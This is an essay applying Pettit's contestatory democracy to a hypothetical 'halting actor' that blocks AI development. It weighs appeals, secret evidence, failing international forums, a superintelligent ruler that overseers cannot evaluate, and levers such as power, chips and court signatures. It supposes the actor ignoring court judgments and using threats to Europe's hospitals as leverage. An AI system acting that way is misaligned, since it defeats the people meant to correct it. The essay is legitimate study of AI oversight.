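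*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2004) describes the familiar picture of democracy, in which a people asserts its collective will much as an autonomous person lives by her own laws. Elections are the obvious way to do this, but they don't help someone the majority dislikes or has forgotten. Pettit therefore adds a second dimension, contestation, in which individuals and groups challenge particular decisions. He has compared citizens to authors when they decide roughly what the government will do, and to editors when they send back what they can't accept.

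To send a decision back, people need:

- published reasons, because nobody can answer a decision without knowing the grounds for it
- a way to be heard that they can afford and are not afraid to use
- a forum that can overturn the decision, and whose members the decision-maker did not choose.

In return, Pettit thinks, citizens who object to the laws of a legitimate state should contest them only within the system, which includes going to court, demonstrating and civil disobedience. They may try to replace an illegitimate regime if the side effects are acceptable. But replacing a halting actor by force might end the halt, so even developers with no fair way to appeal could have good reason not to try. A fair appeal therefore matters more than usual, because they may have no other remedy.

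### Influence and direction

Pettit thinks people should have control over government, and he divides control into influence and direction. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) retells his example of a man who stands in the middle of a junction waving his arms. The man influences the traffic but only causes chaos, whereas a police officer who does the same controls the traffic because she imposes a pattern on it. Similarly, a million angry letters might make the halting actor's staff nervous and erratic without giving the writers any control. The writers would have some control if enough letters about a rule always led to a review of it.

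Pettit wants people to push government in a direction that all of them are disposed to accept, at least if they are willing to live on equal terms with others. He expects public argument to produce this shared direction. To persuade everyone, people have to offer considerations that all can regard as relevant, not just say that a policy suits their own side. Over time these considerations become shared standards, and the government is not allowed to adopt a policy that breaks them.

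Ingham objects that this model achieves less than the theory is supposed to. A policy can meet every standard that everyone shares and still violate one that only some people hold. It could even be unacceptable to every person, each for a different reason.

He also shows that such a system can respond perversely when people change their minds. In his example, adapted here to the halting actor, the actor can hand out permits for medical AI by favouring the poorest countries, favouring the best laboratories, or selling to the highest bidder. Selling is its first choice, favouring the poorest countries its second, and favouring the best laboratories its third.

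1. Ann and Ben both accept a standard of equal opportunity that rules out selling permits. Ben also thinks that merit should decide. Only the shared standard binds the actor, so it favours the poorest countries, which Ben thinks is wrong.
2. Ben then changes his mind. He drops both of his standards and now believes only that permits should go to the poorest countries, which is what the actor is already doing.
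3. Ann and Ben no longer share the standard that ruled out a sale, so the actor sells the permits.

Ben loses the policy he wants because he has come to want it. Ingham proves more generally that popular control, as Pettit models it, must sometimes be perverse in this way unless a single citizen's standards determine the policy, as a dictator's would.

The example is artificial, and a rule against selling permits would protect people for as long as it lasted. But shared standards only narrow the actor's options, and it chooses among the remaining ones according to its own preferences. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba also thinks that Pettit's institutions leave ordinary citizens too weak, because elected legislators have a kind of influence that other people lack. He would give citizens more direct ways to check officials and affect laws. For the halting actor, this might mean a jury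 of ordinary people that could suspend one of its rules.

### Just tough luck

Even a government that people control well will sometimes do things they hate. Pettit gives the example of a decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. By his test, the system dominates her unless she has good reason to think it was just tough luck that the decision went against her. If she does, she can see the decision as she would see bad weather. Otherwise she has grounds for resentment, because somebody decided the matter out of ill will or indifference.

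In the September 2026 version, a decision can pass the tough-luck test even if some of the officials were hostile to her, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility. It can also pass if she wrongly believes they singled her out. She remains free to campaign against the prison afterwards. *Democracy what why how* (2025), a lecture handout, calls the tough-luck test an improvement on the populist test of whether "the popular will" is in power.

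The test works less well when applied to one decision at a time. Suppose the halting actor refuses 10% of all applications but six of the twenty from African laboratories. Each of the six refusals might be tough luck, but if African applications were no worse than others, the chance of six or more refusals would be about 1%. No single laboratory could prove anything had gone wrong, so a forum would need the power to examine the actor's whole record.

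### One voice among eight billion

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that one person's share of control is too small to protect her from anything. "How we vote matters, but how any one of us votes does not," he writes in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Page 99 Test*, a commentary on his book *Against Democracy*. He favours epistocracy, in which people who know more about politics have more political power. In the fuller version, also titled *The Page 99 Test* (2016), he considers an epistocracy with the republicans' favourite institutions, including forums where people can contest decisions. Republicans might object that its citizens lack equal status, but Brennan replies that this objection isn't about freedom or power.

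Pettit argues that nobody can reasonably ask for more than an equal share. He can also answer that people are safe because of the whole system, not because of their own contribution to it. The system passes the tough-luck test if the schoolteacher has equal access to it and it would have stopped a decision that only hostility could explain, whether or not her own vote made a difference.

Brennan could say that his epistocracy would stop such decisions too. He is right that an appeal would do more for the schoolteacher than one vote in eight billion, because a single person can win a court case. Losing the right to bring one would harm her greatly. But somebody has to appoint the judges, and if all Nigerians lost their votes, the people choosing them would have less reason to pick any who took Nigerian cases seriously. Nothing would change if only one Nigerian lost her vote, so Brennan's argument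 about individual votes doesn't show that a whole population can safely go without them.

### A refusal in Nairobi

Suppose the university laboratory in Nairobi applies to train an AI system that would design drugs for resistant tuberculosis. One of its researchers has recently published a paper criticising the halting actor's limits. The actor refuses the application by letter, giving as its only reason that the project poses "an unacceptable risk".

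The head of the laboratory can't tell from this letter whether to change the project, appeal or give up. The office that refused her should have to name the rule it applied, the feature of the project that broke it and the evidence it relied on. By Pettit's standard, everyone must also be able to regard the reason as relevant. The risk that the system could design poisons meets that standard, but the risk that it would compete with the actor's own drug-design service doesn't, because it is relevant only to the actor.

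The actor may have a good reason for saying so little. If its inspectors found that the system could be used to make a new nerve agent, a full explanation might teach others to do the same. But the actor could then base every refusal on evidence that the laboratory never sees.

The European Union's highest court faced a similar problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the court annulled the EU regulation freezing his assets, as it applied to him, because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons, invited his comments and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the highest court upheld that judgment in 2013.

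The 2013 judgment sets out how a court can deal with secret evidence. The authorities may keep evidence from the person concerned if security requires it, but the judges decide whether it does. If the authorities won't show the evidence even to the judges, the court must decide without it. At least one of the stated reasons has to be specific and supported by evidence, and in Kadi's case none was both.

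British courts also use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of someone who can't see it. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must know enough of the case against them to instruct their advocate. The laboratory could have a cleared chemist as well as a lawyer. The actor might tell the public that the project had failed a test for dangerous chemistry, tell the laboratory which part of its design had failed, and show the recipe only to the judges and the chemist.

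The judges would also have to find out whether the researcher's paper affected the refusal. They could remove the names from the application and send it to assessors who had never heard of the laboratory. If they refused it too, the refusal would probably be tough luck, even if the first official had disliked the paper.

### The cost of overturning a refusal

Courts make mistakes, and here a mistake could be far more serious than freeing a guilty man. Suppose the actor refuses 1,000 projects a year, of which 900 are dangerous and 100 are safe. An unusually accurate court overturns 80% of the mistaken refusals and only 2% of the correct ones. Each year it lets through 80 safe projects and 18 dangerous ones. If each dangerous project let through has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 30 years is about 5%.

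A court could impose conditions on a project the actor had refused, instead of closing it or letting it go ahead unchanged. This option weakens the argument, which the actor's defender could make, that nobody should be able to overturn the actor's refusals. The court could tell the laboratory to remove data about poisons, train a smaller system first, or do the work in a secure building under inspection. If such conditions removed 90% of the danger, the risk over 30 years would fall to about 0.5%. The court could also order the actor to run the research itself and give the laboratory the results.

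The project should probably stay closed during the appeal, since the court can reopen it later but can't undo a catastrophe. But delay then favours the actor, because if the laboratory's grant runs out in a year, a two-year appeal has the same effect as a refusal. Appeals can take even longer. Kadi, whose assets the EU froze in 2001, waited almost seven years for his first court victory. The court therefore needs deadlines.

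### Other forums, and how to disable them

The European court could overturn the EU's measures against Kadi but not the Security Council's list. In December 2009, partly because of his case, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson investigates each request and recommends whether to remove the person. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all members of the sanctions committee reject it or one of them refers it to the full Council. By the early 2020s the office had completed roughly 90 cases, about two-thirds of which ended in removal. Kadi came off the list in October 2012.

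This is a good record for an official who can't give the Council orders. But the Ombudsperson covers only one of the Council's sanctions lists, and the Council can ignore her or close her office. The third Ombudsperson, Daniel Kipfer, resigned in 2021 after complaining that the post lacked institutional independence.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which the Bank's board created in 1993, is a more useful model for people who have never dealt with the powerful body directly. Two or more people who think a Bank project has harmed them can complain and ask the Panel to keep their names confidential. The same confidentiality would help people who are afraid to criticise the halting actor. Tuberculosis patients could complain to a similar panel about the refusal in Nairobi, and neighbours could complain if the actor permitted a project they thought dangerous.

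In its first 25 years, the World Bank's Inspection Panel received roughly 130 complaints and carried out about 35 investigations. It reports whether the Bank followed its own policies, but it can't stop a project or award compensation. In the Panel's first case, the Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal in 1995. In 2000, after a critical report from the Panel, China gave up its request for Bank money to move about 58,000 poor farmers onto land that Tibetans and Mongols used, and said it would pay for the project itself. The Panel had influenced the Bank, but the people on that land still had no forum that could stop the project.

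The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization had the binding power that the Panel lacks. It heard appeals in trade disputes, and the winner could retaliate against a country that ignored its rulings. It had seven seats and needed three judges to hear a case, and every WTO member had to agree to each appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, arguing that the judges had exceeded their mandate. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell to one judge and could no longer hear appeals.

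A country that loses the first round of a WTO dispute can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, because the appeals body has no members. A group of 130 WTO members proposed to start filling the seats, but the United States had refused more than 80 times by early 2025. The European Union and several other members set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only those that join. If the halting actor has to approve the judges who hear appeals against it, it could block those appeals by refusing to approve any judges, without disobeying a judgment. The judges should therefore stay in office until their replacements arrive, and their funding should come from a source that the actor doesn't control.

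### Judges who understand less than the actor

Even a secure and well-funded court may not understand the actor's reasons. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost examines what happens without this assumption, using six requirements:

- legitimacy, including reasons that citizens can assess
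- accountability
- corrigibility, which means that people can correct the ruler or shut it down
- non-domination
- subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them
- resilience when something fails.

Existing institutions meet these requirements imperfectly. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on the right to strike, using a procedure that makes the European Commission reconsider. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it. It could have kept the proposal despite the objections. Central banks do better on accountability, because legislators and their economists can see whether inflation is on target and can question or replace the bankers.

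Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as monitoring threats to humanity's survival. A constitution restricts it, people may override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it is trying to do its job. The arrangement still fails four of the six requirements for reasons that better technology won't remove. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, subsidiarity and resilience. The other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new theory, according to Rost, because nobody knows what it means to contest a decision made by something that vastly outperforms everyone who might object.

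Checks that used to work separately also start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to evaluate what the ruler does. Citizens have to understand its reasons, overseers have to assess its performance, and courts have to judge its decisions. If each check independently missed one abuse in five, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three, but up to one in five could if the checks all failed whenever the same experts could not evaluate a decision.

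One could object that a superintelligence was bound to fail a test taken from theories about human government. Rost answers that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, and that its failures reveal unstated assumptions in those theories. That seems fair, but the verdict depends on a distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning that Rost admits is open to dispute. A system's reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, a problem researchers may overcome. It is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with those tools.

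A court can also sometimes check a prediction by the actor's AI without following its reasoning. If the AI predicts that the Nairobi system could design a nerve agent, chemists can test that in a sealed laboratory. But if it predicts that this line of research will lead to an unsafe AGI in eight years, the judges can't test that without taking the risk they want to avoid. The actor exists mainly because of predictions like this, so its court would be weakest in the most important cases.

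Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another. The halting actor has stopped everyone else's AI work, so the court would have to get its system from the actor. The court could run a copy on its own machines, with its own engineers, and ask it to find the best case for the laboratory. This would narrow the gap, though a copy would probably share the original's mistakes and any bias the actor had built into it.

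### Who could make the actor comply

Suppose the judges understand the case and find for the laboratory, but the actor ignores them. No court is stronger than the government it judges. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, despite a federal court order to admit them. The students were able to attend after President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort them. Similarly, a court with no force of its own could restrain the halting actor, provided that someone with power over the actor would obey the court.

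The actor's own staff might have the power to contest its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He was reinstated as chief executive within five days. The employees had more power than the board, but they used it to defeat the body that was supposed to check him. Staff who admire the actor's leaders might side with them against a court too.

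A government could put pressure on the actor more effectively by threatening to cut off its electricity, since a large data centre uses as much power as a city. But if the machines that run the actor's commercial services also detect dangerous AI projects, cutting their power would end the halt too. The actor could ignore the threat, because nobody would risk a catastrophe to get one laboratory its permit. The threat would be more believable if the actor had to keep its commercial services in separate buildings, where a government could switch them off without affecting the halt.

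Cutting off the supply of chips would put pressure on the actor more slowly. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could stop the actor from getting replacements. But if a tenth of its remaining chips wore out each year, it would still have 59% of them after five years, long after the laboratory's grant had run out.

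A government has the most direct control over machines on its own territory, since its police can enter the building and arrest the people who run them. This could work against a company, but not against a state whose own police would have to make the arrests. If all the actor's machines were in one country, that country's government might decide which judgments to enforce, and would then become the real master. Spreading the machines over several countries would make this harder, as long as no single government could restart the whole system.

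All these dependencies could disappear if the actor's AI learned to do without people, so outsiders would have to secure them before the decisive act or very soon afterwards. They could also make enforcement automatic. For example, the actor's commercial services could require a new digital signature from the court every month. If the actor disobeyed a judgment, the court could stop those services by withholding the signature, without using physical force.

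### What AI companies answered to in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Before then, it could write rules and ask questions but could not fine them. It can now demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

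The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding". However, nobody can enforce it in court. In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", but this did not change the accord's legal status.

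Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The three arrangements give outsiders very different means of contesting a decision:

| | Who learns the reasons? | Who has a right to be heard? | Who can change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand them from the company, and must give its own when it acts | The company, before a fine; businesses that build on its model can also complain | The Commission, and then the EU's courts |
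| White House accord | The company's auditor and a committee of its board | Nobody outside the company | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, and anyone they may tell | Nobody outside the company | The company |

Only the EU's system has all the parts of contestation, and it also applies them to the regulator's own decisions. A company that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The schoolteacher in Lagos gets much less from this system, because the Commission can remove a model only from the European market and she has no right to make the Commission act.

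The EU's powers also depend on competition. A company with €50 billion in annual turnover might pay a €1.5 billion fine rather than lose its European customers to a competitor. A halting actor would have no competitors, so it could respond to the fine by threatening to withdraw its AI from Europe's hospitals. The Commission would then have to decide whether enforcing the fine was worth the risk to patients.
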